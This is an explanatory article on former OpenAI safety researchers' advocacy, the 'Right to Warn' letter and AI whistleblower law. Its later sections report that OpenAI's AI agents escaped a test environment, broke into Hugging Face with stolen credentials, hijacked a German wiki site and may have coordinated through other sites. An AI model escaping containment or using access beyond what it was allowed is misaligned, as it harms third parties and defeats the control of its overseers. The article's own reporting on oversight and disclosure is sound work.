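# Public advocacy and whistleblowing by former OpenAI safety staff since 2024

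## Who left OpenAI's safety teams, and what the law protected in 2024

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It develops frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and says it aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a single system as smart as a person. It has also employed researchers to study how such systems could go wrong. From early 2024, a number of them left. Several then argued publicly that the company was taking too little care, and made their case to journalists, regulators, courts and legislatures. The dispute that followed was partly about AI and partly about employment law, specifically what people who work at an AI company may disclose about its risks, and to whom, without being punished.

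Some of the people who left had worked on alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Others had tested models for dangerous abilities or worked on the policy and governance of AI risk.

### The Superalignment team

Much of the early attention fell on the Superalignment team, which OpenAI announced on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led it jointly. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI conceded that it had no solution. Its existing methods relied on humans to judge what a model did, and humans would not be able to judge a system far more capable than themselves. The team planned to build an automated researcher of about human level, then use large amounts of computing power, or compute,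 to have it do much of the alignment work.

To that end, OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The pledge is less strict than it sounds. It was based on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips, and it set no yearly schedule. OpenAI also promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not to the Superalignment team alone, and expected "many teams to contribute".

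The team lasted ten months. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune article, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team never got close to 20 percent. It drew its computing power from the ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for more between budget rounds. One person added that nobody had told the team how to count the 20 percent, which could have meant 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

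These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. The sources' agreement is fairly strong evidence that the team was short of compute. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024, because the pledge had no schedule and was less than a year old. That question no longer mattered once OpenAI closed the team. The sources differed on when the shortage began. Five said that it grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back within days. Another said that the team had been short of compute from the start, which would make it harder to interpret the shortage as a reprisal against Sutskever.

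When Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI told the roughly 25 people remaining on their team that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups.

### Seven departures

Kahn counted at least six safety researchers, besides the two leaders, who had left in the preceding months. Seven people matter most to the advocacy and whistleblowing that followed.

- William Saunders resigned on 15 February 2024. Writing as William S, in *William S's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Saunders described three years on the alignment team and its successor, Superalignment, latterly as manager of four people who studied the inner workings of language models. The post gave no reason for leaving. One came in July, on a podcast: Saunders had not wanted to work for "the Titanic of AI", and, as Windows Central quoted the interview, thought that OpenAI's priorities when it released things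 were "more like a product company".

- Daniel Kokotajlo left in April 2024. Kokotajlo had worked on governance, not on the technical side of alignment. According to VentureBeat, Kokotajlo had joined in the hope that OpenAI would put more into safety research as its systems grew more capable, and resigned after losing confidence that it would act responsibly.

- Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, did not resign. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, reportedly for leaking information, as Fortune (2024) noted. Aschenbrenner later disputed this in a podcast interview, describing the supposed leak as a planning document shared with outside researchers for comment, and attributing the dismissal largely to a memo to board members about weak security. OpenAI has denied that the security concerns led to it.

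- Ilya Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024 and gave no safety reason. His statement, which Gizmodo reproduced, expressed confidence that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" and mentioned a new project of personal meaning to him.

- Jan Leike announced his resignation the same day. His last day was Thursday 16 May, and on the Friday he explained himself in a series of posts on X. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we finally reached a breaking point", in the words that Editor & Publisher carried. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*, quoted the line that became best known, that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

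- Miles Brundage, a policy researcher and OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left in October 2024. Brundage wanted to work on AI policy from outside the industry and to publish more freely, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI, and nor was the world.

- Steven Adler, who had worked on several kinds of safety research, including tests for dangerous capabilities, left in November 2024 and made it public in January 2025. Adler described being frightened by the pace of AI development and called the race between laboratories a very risky gamble.

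The departing staff's statements were less uniform than talk of an exodus suggested at the time. Saunders, Kokotajlo and Leike left because they thought OpenAI in particular was getting its priorities wrong. Brundage and Adler focused mostly on the industry as a whole. Sutskever endorsed OpenAI in his statement. It is hard to know how much weight to give a friendly farewell, though, because OpenAI's exit contracts then discouraged departing staff from criticizing the company.

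A commentary in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, went further and interpreted the end of the Superalignment team as a sign that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a different account in their reply to Leike, which Kahn reports. They thanked him, agreed that safety work had to rise "to match the stakes of each new model", and described an approach based on rigorously testing models then in development, with less emphasis on theoretical work about more powerful future ones. Part of the disagreement was therefore about which research deserved resources. But a preference for testing does not explain why managers kept turning down requests from a team that the company itself had called critical to its mission, and the reply did not address this.

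### Advocacy, leaking and whistleblowing

News reports called many of these people whistleblowers. The word covers several different acts, and the law treats them differently.

Public advocacy means arguing a case openly, using opinions and facts that the speaker is free to share. Leike's posts on X are mostly of this kind. Leaking means passing confidential information to an outsider without permission. Kahn's sources were leaking in this sense, whatever their motives. They described internal budget decisions to a reporter and withheld their names because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity (the share in the company that they had already earned).

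In everyday speech, whistleblowing means an insider exposing something wrong or dangerous. The legal meaning is narrower and covers only protected disclosures, which are reports for which the law forbids retaliation. Retaliation means punishing a person for raising a concern, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) mentions discharge, the threat of discharge, demotion and suspension. Protection depends on what the disclosure contains, who receives it and who makes it. A private memo to a manager can qualify, but a front-page interview may well not, even if it changes government policy.

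None of the reasons listed above was that OpenAI had broken a law, so most of the whistleblower statutes in force in 2024 would not have protected the staff who raised them.

### What the law protected in mid-2024

Employment in the United States is normally "at will", meaning an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or a specific law forbids it. A worker at a private company who raised a concern therefore had to find a law that covered it.

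There was no general federal one. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, an essay in favour of a wider statute, explain that Congress had protected private-sector workers one kind of wrongdoing at a time, usually after a scandal: the Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act followed the financial crisis of 2008. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act does cover reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, with no need for a broken law, but only for government employees. The main provisions that someone at an AI company might have looked to were these:

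| Law | What a worker could report | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Fraud on shareholders and related offences, at publicly traded companies and their contractors | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress |
| Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Possible violations of securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act (1970) | Hazards to workers in the workplace | The employer or the federal safety agency |
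| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | A violation of any state or federal statute, or non-compliance with a local, state or federal rule | A government or law enforcement agency, a superior, a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem, or a public body holding an inquiry |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body |

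OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in 2024, so most of Sarbanes-Oxley did not apply to it. Dodd-Frank covered private companies, but only when the complaint concerned securities.

For staff in San Francisco, the provision that mattered most was *Section 1102.5* of the California Labor Code (2024), which is broad by American standards. It protects employees who report their employer with "reasonable cause to believe" that it broke the law, even if they cannot prove it. An employer may not adopt a policy that stops such reports, punish someone it thinks might make one, or punish a refusal to take part in something illegal. A new employer may not hold an earlier report against a recruit.

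The remedies are modest beside the pay at a frontier AI company. The employee can receive a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a guide for employers by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, also lists damages and attorney's fees. It cites *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes*, the January 2022 ruling in which the California Supreme Court settled how courts should weigh these claims. The worker must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A worker who complains to the state instead must do so within one year, according to the California Labor Commissioner's *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*.

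This protection has three limits. The report must concern a breach of some law or rule, even in testimony to a legislature. Reports to journalists or the public are not covered. The section also does not apply to an employer's action against someone who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets, which is a problem in a business where the evidence of danger is often an unpublished test result. A 2016 federal law eases this last limit by giving immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law.

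Other parts of the California code protect some speech that section 1102.5 does not. The Labor Commissioner's list includes a ban on punishing workers who disclose their working conditions and a ban on company rules that control employees' political activities, though neither was written to address product hazards. A researcher who campaigned for an AI bill in the evenings could have invoked the second ban.

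Suppose that an engineer in San Francisco tests a new model in June 2024 and concludes that it would give a novice real help in making a dangerous pathogen. The company disagrees, or accepts the risk, and decides to release the model. No American law forbade that at the time. If the engineer protests to a manager and the company fires her for it, section 1102.5 gives her no claim, because the danger she reported was not a violation of law. The same is true if she writes to a federal agency. The section also does not cover disclosures to newspapers, and if she gives one the test results, the company may sue her for breach of confidence. Current and former AI company employees raised this problem in the Right to Warn letter that month, calling ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity".

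The law could have protected the engineer if the facts had been slightly different. An engineer in New York with the same worry would have been legally protected if she reported it to her supervisor or a public body. If the San Francisco company had told investors it ran safety tests that it had skipped, its engineer would have had reason to suspect securities fraud and could have gone to the SEC under Dodd-Frank. She would have been protected because of what the company told investors, even though the model was no more dangerous.

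## The former employees' case for a right to warn

In mid-2024, American law gave AI workers little protection when they warned of dangers that involved no rule-breaking. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked the companies to provide that protection themselves. Their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called for four principles on how staff may raise concerns about risk.

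### Who signed

Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Five of them, all former employees, signed by name: Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six signed anonymously, four of them as current employees. The remaining two signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had worked at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic, another frontier AI company.

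No current OpenAI employee signed the letter by name. Kokotajlo said they feared retaliation, in a New York Times story reprinted by the NZ Herald. Nanda was the only named signatory listed with a current job. In a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI #8*, he said that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employer, and that he signed to make clear the letter was not only about OpenAI.

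Three prominent AI researchers endorsed the letter: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Sutskever and Leike did not sign.

Kokotajlo and Ziegler organized the group, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, represented the group without charge. The group did not oppose AI as such. Its letter opens with the belief that AI could bring "unprecedented benefits to humanity", and Saunders and Ziegler have since taken jobs at Anthropic.

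### The argument

The signatories did not number their premises, but the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI carries serious risks, from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction.
2. The companies hold a great deal of unpublished information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how large the different risks are.
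3. They have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and special forms of corporate governance are not enough to change that.
4. They have only weak duties to share some of this information with governments, and no duty to share any with civil society.
5. Employees have the information, but broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the company itself.
6. Ordinary whistleblower law does not help much, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

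The signatories conclude that until there is effective government oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies accountable to the public. They therefore want the companies to let these employees do so.

The claims about information, contracts and law are factual, and someone with the right documents could check them. A company that tests a model before release almost certainly knows things about it that outsiders do not. Kokotajlo's case is good evidence for the claim about contracts. He refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, at the risk of losing his vested equity, yet wrote that he was "still not completely free to speak" because he had accepted confidentiality obligations when he joined.

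The legal premise was broadly right in June 2024, with exceptions such as New York's law. Bullock and Arnold (2025) reached a similar view in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. They considered it highly uncertain whether a company would break the law even if it largely ignored a dangerous test result and misrepresented it in public.

Lawyers disagreed about how far existing law protected such workers. One whom TechTarget interviewed thought that a worker with a valid concern about catastrophe should be covered by the public policy exception, under which courts in many states treat some dismissals as wrongful. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor at the University of Toledo, expected little federal protection unless the worker could fit the concern into an existing statute. Protection that a worker might win in court only after losing her job is a weak reason to speak up, so the signatories' premise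 holds up fairly well despite this disagreement. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* noted that a law protecting certain AI whistleblowers took effect in California at the start of 2026, so the premise no longer describes that state.

The premise about incentives is mostly a judgement, because AI companies' governance might restrain them even though they have money at stake in releasing products quickly. OpenAI was the obvious test, because a nonprofit board controlled its business. Helen Toner, a former board member, said in a podcast that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Verma and Tiku, in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers*, quoted her as saying that it was "basically just impossible" for the board to know how well those processes worked. Wainwright,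 who left OpenAI that June, said that his faith in the nonprofit structure had "significantly waned". Both had seen the company from the inside, though Toner was not a neutral source, having voted to remove Altman.

Kokotajlo gave a more specific example to the New York Times. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board", which was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. By his second-hand account, Microsoft began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Kokotajlo said that after the board learned of the tests, it did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft replied that the tests in India had not used any OpenAI models.

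Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that this was the only specific complaint in the article and suggested that confidentiality agreements might be the reason. But the staff may instead have had little more to report, and outsiders had no way to tell which was true. Not everyone had felt silenced. Ziegler, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021, said in an interview carried by Newsday that he had not feared speaking out internally.

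Even if all six premises are true, the conclusion also requires that the public gain more from employees' warnings than it loses when confidential information gets out. The signatories did not argue for this directly. Lessig came closest when he called employees "an important line of safety defence" that would be lost if they could not speak without retribution. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, among others, thought that disclosing confidential information could be dangerous.

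### The four principles

Saunders was one of the letter's writers, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety* (2024). He later explained his understanding of it in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, where he called the four points "principles, not laws" and sorted them by the kind of information involved. He counted as confidential anything non-public about a company, including its internal discussions. Trade secrets and intellectual property were the part of this information that described how the systems work and could help another organization replicate them and make the company lose its competitive advantage.

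| What the company would promise | Information involved, as Saunders reads it | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No bans on risk-related criticism, and no loss of vested benefits because of it | Public facts and personal opinions | Anyone |
| 2. A verifiably anonymous way to report concerns | Confidential information related to a concern | The board, regulators and an independent expert organization |
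| 3. A culture of open criticism | Confidential information related to a concern, except trade secrets and other intellectual property | The same recipients, and the public |
| 4. No retaliation for public disclosure after other processes have failed | All confidential information related to a concern | The public, on conditions |

The first principle was aimed at contracts like OpenAI's exit agreement. The signatories accepted that companies may protect trade secrets, so they did not ask for an end to non-disclosure agreements, although The New York Times reported that they wanted one. The first principle would achieve little alone. Confidentiality agreements already rule out criticism based on what a person saw inside the company, as Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI employee, observed in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduced. A non-disparagement clause therefore only matters for criticism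 based on public information.

Saunders wanted anonymous reports to go to people inside and outside the company at the same time, so that someone without a conflict of interest could evaluate them. In his example, an employee's report would go to every board member, a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission if the matter concerned it, and a technical expert at a government body without regulatory power. The outside organization would have to keep the details confidential, but ideally it would be credible enough to announce that it had received several concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on some issue. His example of a bad process was a phone line to a single board member who could tell who was calling.

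Saunders interpreted the principle on open criticism broadly. He described a company whose managers say openly at work that they do not care whether its AI systems make fair decisions. An ordinary confidentiality agreement would bar an employee from repeating their remarks outside the company, even though the remarks reveal nothing about how the technology works. Saunders thought the employee should be allowed to repeat them. He also suggested that a company might encourage staff to post monthly about how its safety work was going, "warts and all", and added that quietly reprimanding those who posted bad news would violate the principle.

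### Disclosure as a last resort

The fourth principle is the longest and the most disputed. An employee should first use an adequate process if one exists, and may take confidential information to the public only after it has failed. Without such a process, she may go to the public immediately. Either way, the information must relate to a risk, and the signatories accept that she should avoid releasing confidential material "unnecessarily". The company promises not to retaliate.

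An adequate process has to let staff anonymously reach the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. A company that does not want its researchers talking to newspapers can prevent most of it by setting up such a process, so the principle is partly an incentive to do so. Saunders wrote that employees should never use the option of going public if the other channels are fair and responsive. Mowshowitz thought the principle went too far, but he saw the same purpose in it, because he thought OpenAI, at least, was unlikely to build a working channel unless failing to do so had consequences.

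In June 2024, the signatories complained that they could take their concerns only to "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Since by their account no adequate process existed, a company that accepted the fourth principle that day would have been agreeing to let staff disclose risk-related confidential information to the public immediately. In remarks to CNN that AIWI quotes, Ziegler described a milder arrangement, with a culture and processes that let employees "speak out in targeted ways".

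The fourth principle also overlaps awkwardly with the principle on open criticism. It is odd to require employees to exhaust a reporting process before they disclose "confidential information" if they may already make such information public when it contains no trade secrets. Saunders's reading makes the two principles roughly consistent, because the fourth then adds permission to reveal trade secrets when everything else has failed. That is a much bigger request than the letter's wording suggests, and a company lawyer would probably read the same sentences as requiring staff to use the internal process for everything.

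### A test cut short

In a series of posts that Mowshowitz reproduced, Hilton praised OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published procedure for managing dangerous capabilities, but warned that the teams applying it may have "little recourse" if the company gives them too little time. Suppose, for example, that an evaluator at a frontier AI company has four weeks to test whether a new model can help an amateur attack a power grid. After one week, her managers stop the test because the launch is ten days away. The results look harmless so far, but she has not reached the harder tasks.

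If the evaluator resigns, the ban on non-disparagement clauses lets her write that the company rushes its testing, and the company cannot interfere with her vested equity in response. She can cite its public commitments and launch dates, but this principle does not let her describe her own test, because the test's length is confidential.

She can use the anonymous process to report exactly what happened, and the independent organization can judge whether the missing three weeks mattered. But she may not stay anonymous, because if only four people worked on the test, an accurate report will show that one of them wrote it, however good the reporting software is.

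On Saunders's reading of the principle on open criticism, she could also tell a reporter that the company had cut a four-week test to one week. This would embarrass the company without helping a rival build anything. She would have to leave out how the model works, and the company might claim that the test tasks are its intellectual property too. The signatories required only that such property be "appropriately protected", which would not settle whether the tasks count as intellectual property.

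Suppose that outsiders cannot assess her concern without seeing the results, and that the results reveal trade secrets. If the company has no adequate process, the fourth principle lets her publish what is necessary. If it has one, she must try it first. Saunders gives the example of a company whose policy is to respond within 30 days. The employee waits, hears nothing, and then talks to a reporter, sharing as little confidential information as possible. Waiting 30 days would be too slow for the evaluator because the model launches on the tenth day. The letter contains no exception for urgent cases.

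In Saunders's example the employee gets no answer at all, so the process has clearly failed. It would be harder to judge if the company replied on day 29 that it had considered her report and thought one week of testing was enough. If that reply counts as a failure, the process can never settle a dispute against the person who complained, but if it doesn't, any company can avoid failure by sending a polite refusal. The signatories did not say whether such a reply would count.

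### What the signatories left undefined

The letter does not specify who decides whether a process is adequate. This mattered immediately because OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous integrity hotline and a safety and security committee, as Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to 'human extinction'* reported. By the letter's criteria, these were not enough unless reports also reached regulators and an independent organization. But an OpenAI manager could sincerely think the hotline adequate, and an employee who disagreed might learn this only when the company dismissed her. Saunders wanted companies to tolerate public claims that a process had failed. That would help her, but it would also let the employee be the first to decide whether the process had failed, which was a large part of what critics disliked.

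The term "risk-related" is just as open. Saunders defined a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm now or could cause it in the future. Almost any criticism of an AI product would qualify, although his examples exclude complaints about a manager that have nothing to do with the systems. The breadth was partly deliberate, because Hilton hoped for support from people who study fairness and from open-source developers, as well as from those worried about catastrophe. Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 percent, but the letter gives no probability, so people could sign it without sharing his estimate.

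The drawback of this breadth is that the letter sets no threshold for how serious or likely a danger must be. Employees also do not have to show reasonable grounds for believing in the danger, whereas California's whistleblower law requires such grounds for reports of illegal acts. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a 2025 federal bill, is narrower. It covers a "substantial and specific danger" and, as Bullock and Arnold note, would probably not protect disclosures to the media.

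The signatories were also vague about retaliation. They mentioned vested benefits, and Hilton added that employees may fear being fired and sued for damages. But a company could punish a critic in smaller ways that would be hard to prove. Barnes's examples included enforcing confidentiality policies more strictly and making life harder for the critic's colleagues.

The four principles would be voluntary commitments, which leaves open who would enforce them. Hilton complained that the public has no good way to tell whether AI companies keep such commitments. These might be somewhat easier to check than a promise about testing, because an employee who lost her job for speaking would know it and, under the first principle, could say so. Saunders thought that employees and the public should be able to tell whether a company was broadly respecting the principles. Still, he wrote that trust was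 "a poor way to relate to any corporation", and Kokotajlo wanted a "democratically accountable, transparent governance structure" in charge of the technology. Saunders attached the letter to his September 2024 statement to a Senate subcommittee, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, in which he asked for legal protections for whistleblowers and a clear point of contact.

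## The case for confidentiality and narrower protection

Few of the letter's critics rejected all of it. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI told the signatories they were making a serious error, but he also wrote that whistleblower protections "have to exist in some form". The argument was mostly about whether staff may ever take confidential information outside the company, and if so, to whom.

### Secrecy and trust inside the company

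In its public reply in June 2024, OpenAI told Fox Business that it supported government regulation of AI and had been the first in the industry to ask for it. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had a record of holding technology back until safeguards were in place. The spokesperson also said that 92 percent of Fortune 500 companies used OpenAI's products, and argued that they would not subscribe if the products were unsafe. Besides using the hotline and the safety committee, staff could raise concerns in regular question sessions with the board and at leaders' office hours, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*. Altman had long held that the best way to develop AI safely was to release it to the public, who would help to find its flaws early, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) noted.

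These arguments do not cover every kind of harm. A corporate customer will notice a product that gives wrong answers, but it has little way of seeing a danger to others. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Customers were not in a position to catch this because it happened during OpenAI's own testing.

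OpenAI's statement did not address the letter's fourth principle, on disclosing confidential information as a last resort, but Achiam did in posts that Mowshowitz collected. He thought that such disclosures could be "outright dangerous", however well meant, and that the letter would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to make them on their own judgement. AI companies had long let employees talk publicly about the chance of catastrophe, he wrote, on the single condition that they kept confidential information private. If safety staff reserved the right to break that condition, he feared that product teams would no longer trust them enough to invite them to meetings, and that they would lose their influence over the launches that worried them. He would have accepted a policy limited to "discussions of risk without confidential material".

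The case for secrecy is strongest for a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards, and a leaked description of the company's defences could help a thief. Former staff did not dispute this. Aschenbrenner warned in his security memo that OpenAI needed to protect its weights and algorithms better against espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party.

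The response to the memo is also some evidence of how well internal reporting works. Aschenbrenner says he shared the memo with the board after a major security incident, and that the personnel department gave him an official warning for doing so. He says that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than just warned again. Mowshowitz cautions that this is only one side of the story, and OpenAI disputes it. If Aschenbrenner is right, the company punished him for a report made only to its own board, about secrets it had good reason to protect.

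Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed with Achiam about trust. She wrote that her colleagues had sought her out to discuss launches, even though they knew she might delay one, because they trusted her to be reasonable. This only partly answers Achiam, because Askell was describing objections made inside the company and he was worried about staff who might take them outside. Beth Barnes's experience gives Achiam's argument some support, because after leaving OpenAI she wanted a reputation for honoring agreements she had signed, partly so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information.

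Hilton replied that an employee who discovers a broken safety commitment has "no one to turn to but the company itself". Mowshowitz took a position between the two. He doubted that any promise not to retaliate would be credible, and wanted companies to adopt the first three principles properly. He thought that in a real emergency an employee should break the rules and accept the consequences, but that companies should at least not sue or blacklist people who did so. The risk of dismissal would then discourage frivolous leaks. But the employees most willing to take that risk would be those who are most certain or can best afford to lose a salary, and they are not necessarily the ones who are right.

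OpenAI again cited trust in October 2026, after it had dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information. The researchers had written to its safety oversight groups that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI answered, in a statement carried by ABC News, that its work required "a high degree of trust" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Achiam expected product teams to stop talking if safety staff leaked, while the researchers expected firings to silence safety staff. Neither prediction has more than anecdotal support so far.

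The companies' view also assumes that they will tell the public what it needs to know. The most awkward case for OpenAI is its agents' hijacking of a German wiki site. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that the company apparently knew about the hijacking for months and disclosed it only after independent researchers had. In September 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited the researchers' suggestion that OpenAI had known by June. The office asked when OpenAI learned that its agents might have used other sites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed the incidents. OpenAI has since conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosure.

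### Reports to government, but not to the press

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, a research institute that advises on AI law, wants the law to protect more reports than it does now, but only if they go to the government or stay within the company. After the October 2026 dismissals, he wrote that he knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside AI safety organizations, and that in his opinion they "probably shouldn't be" protected. He withheld judgement on the dismissals themselves, adding in the statement quoted by Nolan that the lack of legal protection did not necessarily make them "right or acceptable".

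Bullock gave his reasons for favoring narrower protection in *A Right to Warn*, a 2025 podcast he made with Rozenshtein and Patja. One was that companies have a fair interest in keeping valuable trade secrets out of newspapers, where competitors would see them. Bullock and Arnold add that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees "steal from their former employers with impunity". The AI Whistleblower Protection Act had sponsors from both parties and no open opposition from industry, and Bullock also thought that making the bill as broad as possible would put this at risk.

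Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who interviewed Bullock, doubted that the bill protected disclosures to the right recipients. He said the government might do nothing with a report that a model made biological attacks easier, and that the bill would do more for safety if it also covered disclosures to the New York Times. Bullock called this "a perfectly valid argument" and conceded that the government then had almost no ability to act on what it learned. But he saw the bill as a "building block", because officials have to understand an industry to regulate it well, and better information now would help later laws. In the meantime, he said, a worried employee could still talk to a reporter or a watchdog group anonymously, but "might get fired for it".

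Reporting to the government works well in some fields. Bullock and Arnold note that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to whistleblowers since 2012. But the SEC has rules to enforce and the power to investigate, and someone who reports a dangerous AI model may find no agency that has both.

Suppose an employee had seen the danger of the Hugging Face break-in beforehand and told a government body. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would have protected her. The federal bill would probably have protected her if the danger was specific enough, but it would not have given anyone the power to stop the test.

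Officials also had difficulty getting answers afterwards. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for the logs of the incidents, and a follow-up letter from his office called the company's response "insufficient" because it had not released them. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* reports that a coalition of AI policy and safety leaders urged the administration to open an independent investigation. Some agencies can demand answers. Around the end of September, California's attorney general issued OpenAI a subpoena, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. But they acted about two months after the break-in became public and under heavy press coverage, a pressure that a confidential tip would not have created.

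The German wiki is a harder case for Bullock's rule. An employee who knew about the hijacking in June might reasonably have wanted to warn whoever ran the site. But that person is a private third party, so on Bullock's account of the law, OpenAI could have fired the employee for giving the warning, even if she revealed nothing about how its models work.

The argument about front pages is also weaker for private safety groups than for newspapers. An evaluator that has signed a confidentiality agreement may keep a secret about as well as a government office. A better defence of the rule is that a legislature can easily name an agency but would struggle to define which private groups deserve trust, since some may have ties to a competitor. The signatories proposed to solve this by having each company set up a reporting channel to an independent organization in advance.

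Even reports to the government carry a legal risk. The 2016 federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only suspected violations of law, and the bill protects only "lawful" acts. An employee who gave officials trade secrets to prove a danger that broke no law might therefore not be protected by either. Bullock thought a judge might excuse such an employee on public policy grounds, but that possibility offers little assurance to someone deciding whether to report.

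Rozenshtein also raised a concern similar to Achiam's about meetings. If the law protected whistleblowers strongly, companies might screen recruits for loyalty or share sensitive information with fewer people, and the public could learn less. Bullock doubted that companies were worried enough about whistleblowers to do this, since they had barely objected to the bill. That was a reasonable view in June 2025, but OpenAI's dismissals the following year make it less convincing.

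Whistleblower campaigners have largely accepted the bill's design. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) judge that the bill already meets most requirements for strong legislation, but they want to amend five areas, including reporting channels.

### Doubts about the messengers

Some critics doubt the people giving the warnings. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter, named only as Anton, who mocked the letter as a claim to the right to leak whenever "the vibes are off". Bullock made the point more carefully. He wants the law to protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger", partly to filter out "unfounded or vague worries" about future systems, such as a Google employee's claim that an early chatbot was sentient. He accepted that this standard may exclude someone who has good evidence of a serious danger but can't say what form the harm will take.

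Kokotajlo's forecasts are open to this criticism. In 2024 he gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2027, and nobody could check that figure against a document. The signatories' warning about losing control of autonomous AI systems looks less speculative since the Hugging Face break-in. But a break-in at one company does little to support the most extreme part of the warning, that losing control could lead to human extinction.

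Another criticism is that a focus on catastrophe leaves out harms people already suffer. Bloomberg Government applied this criticism to SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI transparency, whose whistleblower protections centre on catastrophic risk. The law's threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This excludes bias in hiring, the energy costs of data centres and harm to children's mental health. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the threshold is too high and that a good-faith belief is not enough to meet it.

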